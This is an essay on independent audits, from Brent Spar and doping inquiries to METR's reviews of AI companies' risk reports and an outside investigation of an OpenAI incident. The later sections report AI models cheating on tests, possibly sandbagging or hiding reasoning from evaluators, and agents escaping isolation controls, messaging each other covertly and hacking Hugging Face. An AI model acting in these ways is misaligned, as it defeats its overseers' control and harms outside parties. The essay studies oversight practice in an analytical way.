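DNV finished its inventory in October and estimated that 75 to 100 tonnes of hydrocarbons remained, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *DNV inventories contaminants on Brent loading buoy* (1995). Greenpeace's figure was at least 55 times that estimate, which was itself 40% to 90% higher than Shell's. DNV considered Shell's assessment of the contents professional and fairly accurate "with one glaring exception", as The Independent's *'Glaring error' on Brent Spar toxic waste* put it.

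Shell paid for the inventory, but the result was easy to believe because DNV had found more oil than Shell had found, and Greenpeace had withdrawn its own estimate before DNV published. Times Higher Education's *The beached buoy* judged that the inventory had largely settled what was on board, while the argument over whether Shell could or should have sunk the buoy continued.

The two sides' positions had never depended much on the tonnage. Greenpeace withdrew the number in its apology but still insisted that preventing burial at sea was right, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Greenpeace Admits Error Against Shell* (1995). The Times Higher Education article that described Greenpeace's complaint about guesswork defended Shell's plan, arguing before the inventory was complete that the case for sinking the buoy would hold even if all of Shell's figures were four or five times too low. Someone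 who believes that companies should not dump waste at sea has little reason to change their mind because the buoy holds 100 tonnes of oil. A driver who had joined the boycott because of the 5,500 tonnes did have a reason to reconsider, but the correction came more than two months after Shell had backed down.

Shell admits in its *Brent Spar Dossier* that it "did not win public acceptance" even though independent scientists supported its proposals. From January 1998 Shell dismantled the buoy in Norway, where builders used sections of it in a new ferry terminal. The encyclopedia entry *Brent Spar* puts the total cost of disposal at about $96 million. According to DW's *Brent Spar Revisited, 10 Years On*, Greenpeace, whose credibility had suffered, set up a research department and began requiring measurements from two independent laboratories before publishing.

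### The Vrijman report on Lance Armstrong

In 1999 laboratories had no valid urine test for EPO, a hormone that helps endurance athletes by raising the number of red blood cells. In 2004 the French anti-doping laboratory began testing stored urine from the 1999 Tour de France for a research project, partly to find out how well EPO survives in stored samples. The laboratory knew the samples only by number. On 23 August 2005 the newspaper L'Équipe reported that six samples containing EPO had come from Lance Armstrong, who had just won his seventh Tour. Its journalist had identified him from doping control forms, which carry the rider's name and the sample number. The International Cycling Union (UCI) had given the journalist 15 of these forms with Armstrong's consent.

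The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which governments and sports bodies fund to set and police the rules, urged the UCI to investigate. By October WADA had decided that the UCI was not interested and sent out its own questions. The UCI then announced an inquiry by Emile Vrijman, a lawyer who had run the Dutch anti-doping agency and later defended athletes accused of doping. According to Cyclingnews' *UCI appoints independent expert for 1999 Tour samples*, the UCI said it did not leave the matter to WADA because WADA was "an involved party". WADA had indeed taken an interest in the laboratory's project from the start, but the UCI was just as involved because it had released the forms.

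In May 2006 the inquiry published its report, *Independent Investigation Analysis Samples from the 1999 Tour de France* (Vrijman, van der Veen and Scholten, 2006), which examined how the laboratory had obtained its results. Because the laboratory had followed research procedures, nobody could confirm the results as a disciplinary case requires, so Vrijman argued that they did not count as positive tests. He recommended clearing Armstrong of suspicion and told the press that his report exonerated the rider completely. He also accused the laboratory and WADA of conduct that might have broken testing rules, and questioned the ethics of WADA's chairman, Dick Pound.

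In an official statement, WADA attacked the report on almost every available ground:

- On method, WADA argued that Vrijman had judged a research project by the rules for disciplinary tests.
- On independence, it pointed out that the UCI was paying Vrijman and had seen at least two drafts, whereas WADA had seen none. The UCI's former president had described a draft highly critical of WADA to Pound in February 2006, a month before Vrijman sent WADA any questions.
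- On scope, it objected that Vrijman had not seriously asked why Armstrong and the UCI had let a journalist have the forms.
- On publication, it complained that reporters had received the report before WADA or even the UCI.

The UCI was annoyed about the leak too, according to Cyclingnews' *UCI, WADA and Armstrong react to Vrijman's report*. WADA's claim to be a bystander was weak, since Vrijman had accused it of pressuring the laboratory. WADA replied that it had only expressed an interest in the findings.

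About a year later Vrijman, in *The 'official statement from WADA on the Vrijman report'*, remarked that his findings had met with little or no substantive criticism. He had a point on the narrow question of whether the tests could justify a ban, since WADA agreed that they could not and had said that punishment was out of the question because the project was research. The two sides disagreed about what followed. A test that cannot support a ban may still be good evidence that a rider took EPO, and Dopeology's *Vrijman investigation* notes that the inquiry did not dispute what L'Équipe had reported about the contents of the samples. Vrijman therefore had grounds for saying that the UCI could not discipline Armstrong on these results, but not for saying that Armstrong was innocent.

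New evidence from other sources ended the argument about Armstrong. In 2012 the US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) banned him for life, relying heavily on testimony from former teammates, and in January 2013 he admitted to doping in all seven of his Tour victories. An independent commission on cycling's past later found that Vrijman's inquiry had been far less independent than WADA knew. Stickybottle's *Armstrong EPO report drafted by his own lawyer and agent* describes how Vrijman met senior UCI figures in January 2006 to discuss what he would produce, and how Armstrong's representatives then helped draft the report.

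WADA was right to distrust the process, although it could prove only part of what was wrong. If Vrijman had been required to publish his drafts and everyone's comments on them, readers would have discovered the rest in 2006. But Armstrong's confession does not refute Vrijman's conclusion about the status of the tests. The review was badly compromised, but its answer to that narrow question was defensible. Vrijman then used that answer to support a much broader claim, which was false.

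### The swimmers' hotel

In early January 2021, officials took 60 urine samples from swimmers at a national competition in Shijiazhuang, China. Of these, 28 samples from 23 swimmers at seven clubs contained trimetazidine (TMZ), a banned heart drug. The concentrations were low, between 0.1 and 1.7 nanograms per millilitre, and the lowest was at the limit of detection.

China's anti-doping agency, CHINADA, concluded that the swimmers had unknowingly eaten contaminated food at their hotel. More than two months after the competition, the Chinese authorities took 910 samples at the hotel and found traces of TMZ in seasoning carts, a kitchen drain and a ventilation hood. They found none in the food and never identified the source. CHINADA brought no cases against the swimmers. It also did not formally notify them of their results or suspend them while it investigated, though the rules required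 both.

WADA could appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) until 4 August 2021. Its senior scientist, Olivier Rabin, estimated that the highest readings would have required a swimmer to swallow a few micrograms of TMZ, which he thought was a lot for contamination. The strongest trace in the kitchen was 0.2 nanograms per millilitre, a concentration at which five litres would contain only one microgram. But hotel staff had emptied and refilled the seasoning containers since January, so the original concentration could have been much higher. Rabin and a colleague still had doubts, but Rabin could not rule out contamination. An outside lawyer advised that an appeal would probably fail, and WADA closed the case. Several of the swimmers competed at the Tokyo Olympics that summer, and some won medals.

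The media made the positive tests public in April 2024. WADA's director general then engaged Eric Cottier, a Swiss prosecutor, to examine whether WADA's handling of the case showed any sign of bias towards China, undue interference or other impropriety, and whether its decision not to appeal was reasonable. In *Investigation Report*, Cottier (2024) stressed that he could not judge whether the swimmers had doped, since only CAS could have done that.

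### What Cottier examined

Cottier worked mainly from files that WADA had selected by keyword. WADA's general counsel, Ross Wenzel, sorted the files attached to emails and messages. In 2021, as an outside lawyer, Wenzel had taken part in the review that produced the advice against appealing. This arrangement invited suspicion. As a sensible precaution, Cottier had forensic specialists at the University of Lausanne search WADA's systems using their own keywords. The specialists found some further documents, including an opinion by three Chinese scientists, but nothing that changed the overall account of the case.

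He decided not to interview the WADA staff involved because he thought the files and his experts had made interviews unnecessary. The Beijing laboratory still had the urine samples, but he did not order a new analysis because nobody had alleged tampering or a laboratory error. A new analysis could have confirmed that the urine contained TMZ, but it probably would not have shown how it got there.

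Cottier also commissioned an expert in how the body processes drugs. He ruled out effective doses during the competition, but could not tell contamination from a course of TMZ that had ended 5 to 11 days beforehand. He found "no scientific argument of a pharmacokinetic nature" for preferring either explanation.

Cottier then examined the results of one swimmer, who had tested negative on 22 December and positive on 1, 2 and 3 January. In a Chinese experiment, volunteers' TMZ levels took at least 11 days after a short course to fall as low as the swimmers' readings. On that evidence, the swimmer could not have taken a course between the negative test and the first positive one, which were only ten days apart. The drug's manufacturer said the fall would take four or five days, so the swimmer could have started a course on 23 December and stopped on 27 or 28 December. Cottier called this "just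 about possible" but highly unlikely.

He found no favouritism or interference, and he judged the decision not to appeal reasonable. But he wrote that CHINADA had ignored fundamental rules and that WADA's silence about this was "curious" and hardly compatible with its role. WADA's records were so disorganised that he had trouble establishing what had happened when. He rejected WADA's argument that the workload before an Olympics was a reason to avoid an appeal.

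### What USADA disputed

Both sides welcomed parts of the report. CHINADA (2024) said the report made clear that the case was one of group contamination, although Cottier had expressly declined to decide that question. USADA's *Shortcomings of Cottier Report* attacked his conclusions at length, then quoted his criticisms of WADA under a heading claiming vindication.

When Cottier issued his initial findings in July 2024, USADA objected that he was not independent because WADA had "handpicked" him and set the scope of his review. It also questioned whether WADA had been able to alter the report before publication, though it offered no evidence of this. Cottier's criticisms of WADA make it unlikely that he was simply speaking for it, and the limits on what he was asked to decide seem a more serious problem than any personal bias. He was asked whether it was reasonable for WADA not to appeal,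 and even a perfect answer would leave swimmers who had raced against the 23 wondering whether their rivals had doped.

Some of USADA's criticisms of the evidence are persuasive. Cottier's drug expert had argued that contamination was more likely because all the positive swimmers stayed at the same hotel. USADA replied that nearly all the competitors were staying there. If 95% of them were, and the drug had nothing to do with the hotel, there would still be a 0.95²³, or about 31%, chance that all 23 positive swimmers were guests there. The shared hotel is therefore only about three times as likely under contamination as under doping. USADA added that athletes who stay together may also dope together.

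The number of clubs is better evidence, because swimmers from seven clubs are unlikely to have taken the same drug at the same time by coincidence. A shared kitchen would explain it, but so would a centrally organised doping programme, and USADA said there had been credible reports of one in China. USADA had itself passed tips to WADA, and asked why Cottier did not mention some of them. It also denied his statement that it had failed to follow up a tip in 2023, and said it had a record of the phone call. Cottier could easily have checked with USADA, but he never contacted it. None of this proves that the swimmers doped, but it weakens the grounds for his confidence that WADA had shown him everything relevant.

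Cottier's reasoning about the appeal is also open to question. He argued that WADA could challenge the contamination theory only with another theory at least as plausible, and that it had none. But his legal expert said that a positive test normally establishes a violation, and that an athlete who blames contamination must show that it is more likely than the alternatives. WADA could therefore have argued before CAS that contamination was unproven, without having to prove doping. The expert suggested that WADA could have lodged an appeal as a precaution and withdrawn it later, as the swimming federation did. Cottier disagreed, partly because an appeal would have involved 23 people in a long case, though they had never received formal notice.

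### Reforms, unpaid dues and another contaminated meal

WADA's executive committee set up a working group to turn Cottier's remarks into reforms and approved the group's recommendations, according to WADA's *Working Group Cottier Report Implementation* (2024). The United States was not satisfied, so it withheld its dues for 2024 and 2025 and automatically lost its seat on the committee. Carveth (2026), in *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist*, puts the unpaid total at $11.4 million by November 2026 and reports that WADA's risk committee now considers finances the agency's biggest risk.

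An American law of February 2026 blocks payment of US dues to WADA until external experts have audited the agency. eNCA's *WADA shrugs off USA withholding dues* reports WADA as saying that independent auditors already check its financial statements every year. But accurate accounts do not show whether WADA handles doping cases properly. The law also gives WADA little financial reason to agree to an audit unless it expects to pass. According to Steptoe's *US tensions with WADA continue against an Olympic backdrop*, the audit must demonstrate that WADA's governing bodies "are operating consistent with their duties", so an audit that found serious faults would not release the money.

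The dispute has since spread to the Olympics. Xiang (2026) reports in *WADA tightens Olympic anti-doping rules despite US opposition* that from January 2027 the host country's anti-doping agency will no longer help to plan the testing or choose which athletes to test at the Games. There is a good case for this independence, since a national agency may be tempted to go easy on its own athletes. The change will also reduce the role of USADA, WADA's most persistent critic, at the 2028 Los Angeles Games. WADA's executive committee did not invite American officials when it discussed the proposals in June, and a spokesman told the Associated Press that this was because of the unpaid dues. Because WADA benefits from the reform, leaving an opponent out of the discussion makes the reform harder to trust.

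In another case the two agencies' roles were reversed. The American sprinter Erriyon Knighton tested positive in March 2024 for traces of trenbolone, a steroid. An American tribunal accepted that they came from contaminated oxtail, and USADA did not appeal. WADA appealed, arguing that Knighton had not shown that the meat was the source, and CAS banned him for four years. In December 2026 WADA announced that Switzerland's highest court had upheld the ban (Zhang, 2026, *US sprinter Knighton loses appeal, four-year ban upheld*).

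WADA relied on the burden of proof against Knighton, after deciding not to do so against the 23 swimmers. This difference alone does not prove favouritism, because 23 positive tests at once suggest a shared source much more strongly than one athlete's positive test does. But in Knighton's case both sides could put their evidence to a tribunal with the power to decide what had happened. No tribunal has heard the swimmers' case, and Cottier had neither the power nor the instructions to act as one.

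### Agreeing on the reviewer and the question

After Cottier's full report came out, USADA called for a new investigation in which neutral third parties would choose both the investigator and the scope. AI companies could adopt this idea before any scandal. At present, those who distrust a company have no say in who evaluates it or what the evaluator asks. The company could invite one of its critics to help word the questions and agree on the evaluator before anyone knows the answers. Both sides would then find it harder to complain about the scope.

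Both sides should also see any draft at the same time. METR, unlike Vrijman, disclosed that the companies had seen a draft of its *Frontier Risk Report*. Publishing the companies' comments as well would let readers judge the resulting changes.

Before an audit begins, each side could write down which results would change its mind. Shell and Greenpeace would probably have found that their disagreement was not really about the quantity of oil. An AI company might learn that some of its critics want better evidence about a particular safeguard, which an evaluator can supply, while others object to anyone building more powerful models and are unlikely to be persuaded by a favourable test of the current one.

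## Outside reviews of AI companies' written safety arguments

Shell and Greenpeace disagreed about how much oil was in a buoy, and DNV could settle that with an inventory. An AI company's claim that its models pose "very low" risk is harder to check, because it rests on reasoning about what the models can do, what they might try to do and who would notice. METR has published several reviews of such reasoning, mostly of Anthropic's risk reports.

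### How to take a risk report apart

Suppose the spice importer writes a paper arguing that its paprika is safe. It says that the contaminant comes only from the soil of one valley and that none of its farms are there, so no jar can exceed 10 mg/kg. A reviewer could work through this in four steps:

1. List the claims, including any the importer left unstated. Here it has also assumed that it knows where all its paprika comes from.
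2. Trace each claim to its evidence. The claim about the farms might rest on delivery records or only on a supplier's word.
3. Look for missing paths to harm. A dirty grinding mill could contaminate paprika from a clean farm.
4. Ask whether the conclusion would follow if every claim were true. In this case it would not, because of the mill.

A reviewer can agree with a safety claim but reject the argument for it. For example, someone who had tested jars of paprika from several supermarkets could agree with the importer that the paprika is safe, but reject the importer's argument. METR therefore rates three things separately for each major claim: whether the company presented its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees with the claim. It grades its objections as minor, significant or critical. A critical objection is serious enough for METR to reject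 the main conclusion.

A reviewer can judge how strongly evidence supports a claim by asking how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. For example, if a supplier signs purity certificates for 95% of clean batches and 90% of contaminated ones, a certificate is almost no evidence that a batch is clean. A buyer who thought a batch was 80% likely to be clean should raise that estimate to only about 81% after seeing its certificate. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to an argument by Google DeepMind.

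### A survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. A model that could do researchers' jobs might speed up the development of weapons or more powerful AI so much that safety work could not keep up. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of the company's entry-level researchers, and it treated AI research as an early indicator of automation in other fields.

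Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of research ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools.

The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 1% would have chosen it, and so would someone who put it at 45%, so METR concluded that the answers could not show that the chance was very low. It also doubted that employees could judge the chance accurately, because its own trials had shown how poorly people estimate AI's effect on their work.

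METR also criticised the survey's wording. Employees first read that the survey was one of the main inputs for "ruling out" a higher danger level, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR rated these problems and the small sample as minor.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, five of the 16 employees at first gave a more worrying answer. Three thought the replacement likely and two thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Checking only the unwelcome answers creates the same bias as looking for laboratory errors only after a positive asbestos test, although METR, which saw summaries of the conversations, had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. One of the five never directly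 answered the question, even after the follow-up, and Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no.

METR also found two gaps in the argument itself. Anthropic had considered only full automation, but METR pointed out that AI could dramatically speed up research well before that. For example, models might write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people only chose the direction. Anthropic also gave no argument that AI research would be automated before dangerous work in fields such as biology. METR thought this was probably true but wanted evidence.

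METR's ratings show how it could accept a conclusion without accepting the case for it:

| Anthropic's claim | METR on the reasoning | METR on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate research in key fields and is not very close to it | Significant issues | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | Significant issues | Agrees |

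METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had reported Opus 4.6 automating any key field since its release. The lack of such reports is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but Anthropic could not have had it when deciding whether to release the model. Evidence from public use is also unavailable for a model that only the company's staff can use.

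METR began the review on 6 March and sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March. On 27 April it sent two versions of the finished review, one of the existing risk report and one that assumed Anthropic would make the corrections METR expected. The main correction was to say that one employee had not directly answered the survey. In the second version, METR therefore withdrew one significant and one minor objection and no longer criticised how the evidence was presented. It still found the evidence inadequate because correcting the count did not change the survey's design. For future surveys, it recommended more participants, neutral wording and an option such as "less than 1%".

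METR published both versions in May and told readers to rely on the original. By comparing the two versions, readers can see which faults the company corrected only after an outsider noticed them.

### Two reviews of sabotage risk

Anthropic wrote its first risk report in the summer of 2025, about the chance that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would commit sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic examined nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data. It also gave three general reasons for thinking the risk was very low: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

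METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the report's conclusion and found the evidence strong enough to support it. Its main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. Anthropic had argued that a deceptive model would need to plan its deception without writing anything down, and that Opus 4 seemed unable to do this. METR replied that training might make misbehaviour "instinctual", so the model would not need to plan it. This would be more likely if training had penalised the model for writing down bad intentions, because the model could have learned to leave them out.

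METR had asked Anthropic about pressure on the model's written reasoning in a checklist of assumptions. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer working only from the published text would have had no reason to doubt the first answer, and Anthropic apparently had not doubted it either before METR asked for details.

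Other answers were harder to check. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It got permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist, a sensible way to detect misstatements, but had conducted only one interview by the time of publication. METR acknowledged that it had to assume good faith on many points, and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

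The review of the sabotage report for Opus 4.6, published in March 2026, was more critical. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it had two major objections to the evidence. It thought Anthropic's tests for bad goals might have missed something, partly because of evaluation awareness and partly because outsiders had already found misbehaviour that those tests had not caught. In its own time-horizon tests, for example, METR found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it did not use identical methods to look for them. METR also objected that Anthropic had offered little evidence to set an upper limit on what the model could do. The main evidence was the survey of 16 employees.

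Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests, and METR rated its agreement with this claim as "uncertain". METR could still accept the overall conclusion because successful sabotage would also require the model to carry out a complex plan without being caught by Anthropic's monitoring. METR also said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In 2025, METR had found the company's evidence sufficient.

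Private correspondence with Anthropic both eased and raised METR's concerns in these reviews. During the 2025 review, Anthropic's revisions and answers helped reduce METR's list of objections from 17 minor and 6 significant to 9 minor and 3 significant, even though METR added some new ones. During the 2026 review, Anthropic disclosed flaws in an experiment on whether Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed. The model had probably done worse than Anthropic had reported, which was slightly reassuring, but the disclosure also made METR slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

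### Seventeen recommendations for gpt-oss

METR reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b before the model's release. An outside review was especially useful then because OpenAI planned to publish the weights, and a developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. OpenAI had tested what a malicious user could do by retraining the model, and whether the retrained model would reach the "High" danger threshold in OpenAI's safety framework for biological and chemical weapons or for cyberattacks.

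OpenAI asked only for recommendations that concerned better elicitation or additional tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and were feasible within 14 business days using data that OpenAI could obtain. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. The deadline made sense for a company about to launch a product, but it excluded longer experiments, however informative.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17, while METR counted eight as adopted and one as partly addressed. OpenAI adopted five of METR's seven recommendations on elicitation but only two of its six for additional tests.

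Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a biology test. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all of the four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so that test might determine whether a model counted as "High". OpenAI corrected faults that had inflated the scores and reran all the models. It also retrained gpt-oss on laboratory protocols containing deliberate mistakes, which gave the model more relevant practice and made a low score more convincing.

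OpenAI gave METR its reasons for declining the other recommendations. METR's published account concentrates on the urgent request that OpenAI had only partly met, for clear criteria for calling a model "High". OpenAI first answered that it decides through "a holistic process" that takes account of test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not disclose them. METR could therefore help improve the measurements but could not check the conclusion OpenAI drew from them.

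### Reviewing Google DeepMind's safety case from outside

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Google DeepMind published one arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need two abilities to succeed at this: stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans, and situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

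Six reviewers, among them the safety consultant Robin Bloomfield, each spent about a day a week on this safety case for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the case's main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end.

Barrett and colleagues concentrated on the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had supported this premise by claiming that people under ordinary supervision cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers found counter-examples. In July 2024, one faulty CrowdStrike software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software update sent millions of unintended orders to the market in 45 minutes.

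DeepMind could reply that the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital failures were accidents, while its argument concerns deliberate sabotage. But the CrowdStrike example still weakens the premise, because a model deliberately causing a similar outage might also need to get only one bad change accepted. The Knight Capital example is less persuasive because the loss was below $1 billion, the minimum for severe financial harm under the reviewers' definition. The reviewers chose that definition because DeepMind had not provided one.

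The reviewers also judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did not show exceptional stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. This was because the model might have been sandbagging, and DeepMind had not made clear which tools and memory it would have in practice. The reviewers then wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case fails. Writing a counter-case makes a reviewer look for the strongest opposing argument instead of collecting small faults.

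Barrett and colleagues worked at a distance from DeepMind, so they could not tell whether it had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini or had published it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which may be too severe for a research paper. They also spent time working out risks that DeepMind might already have analysed in private. They suggest that with closer contact they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for what was missing. Because they relied on public material, however, any reader can check their criticisms against DeepMind's paper.

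### How fast Anthropic is moving

Six months after the survey, Anthropic published a second risk report. By then it had to address a possibility METR had accused it of leaving out, that AI might speed up research without fully automating it. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for this, which Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By that point, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor all of its internal AI development.

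In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

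METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR also said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

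On the same day, METR published a separate estimate of the pace of Anthropic's research, based on 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviews with staff. It used an index that combines many test scores into one scale. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR estimated that the overall pace was about twice the earlier rate, but thought it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

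Access affected the result. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had recently published because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone using only public models could still argue that there had been one jump and otherwise no change in pace.

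METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed about 80% of it to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold could depend on this percentage. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone has made research about 1.8 times as fast, slightly less than the threshold requires. With METR's range for the overall pace, the figure could be from about 1.2 to 2.6. This estimate is rough because AI was probably already helping somewhat during the earlier period. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read the report and Anthropic's policy, thought that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

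Employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, those using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company equally. METR also warned that its index may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

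NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team, and Brinsa attributes the estimate of a doubling to most of the staff who worked on the assessment. Readers cannot judge the dispute because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The published test scores give some support to the doubling, but accepting the 80% figure depends far more on trusting METR.

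Sam McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. He defended the redactions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its policy, ETV Bharat reports. He did not say in this response whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, which was the claim METR had set out to check.

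### Effects on reports and releases

Anthropic's August report rated the risk of misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In March, METR had questioned Anthropic's tests for such behaviour. But the company's models had also become more capable by August, so METR's criticism may have had little effect on the rating.

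None of the published reviews records a delayed or cancelled release. The gpt-oss review came early enough to affect the release and led to better tests, but OpenAI had not asked METR whether to release the model. Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 were already in public use before METR finished reviewing the arguments about them. METR eventually agreed each time that the catastrophic risk was low or very low, so nobody has yet seen what Anthropic would do if METR disagreed before a launch.

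A review of a written argument can also miss a safeguard that has stopped working. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its automated filters against chemical and biological misuse. METR had not reviewed the sections of the February report on such misuse, but reading them would probably not have revealed a gap that Anthropic had missed. METR did report several new vulnerabilities from direct testing in March 2026, when one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents.

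The reviews are also slow. METR's review of the February research section took nine weeks, and its review of the August section appeared almost 12 weeks after Anthropic's report. By the time METR confirmed that the risk from the mid-July models had been low, Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models.

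## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

METR's reviews of risk reports dealt with potential harm, but it also got a chance to examine actual harm that OpenAI's models caused in July 2026.

OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, with controls meant to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past those controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The models were working as agents, each copy pursuing its own task. About 1,200 of these agents found a way to exchange messages, which OpenAI had not intended, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *After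 Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page account of the incident, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The longer account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was under contract to METR.

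### The terms

The investigators reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. It gave them two days on OpenAI's premises to answer seven questions:

- Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
- What instructions had the agents received?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
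- Did they work together?
- Did the test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI added the last question, which invites an answer that partly blames the test, and the answer did so. An estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to attack in the way the test required, which led agents to look for ways to cheat. This finding is still useful because any developer could make the same mistake.

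The agreement excluded questions about how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the investigators read came from the last seven days. OpenAI explained the end date by saying that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day. But agents kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, and they had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. The period therefore suits a study of the attack on Hugging Face better than a study of whether OpenAI can control its agents.

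METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the evidence. The investigators were free to describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The private version of the report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

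OpenAI saw several drafts of the investigators' report and commented on more than confidential material. The investigators changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response. They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and had no mandate to check its claims. They had not agreed to anything in it, though a reader who sees the two reports together could easily assume that one confirms the other.

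### How two days became six

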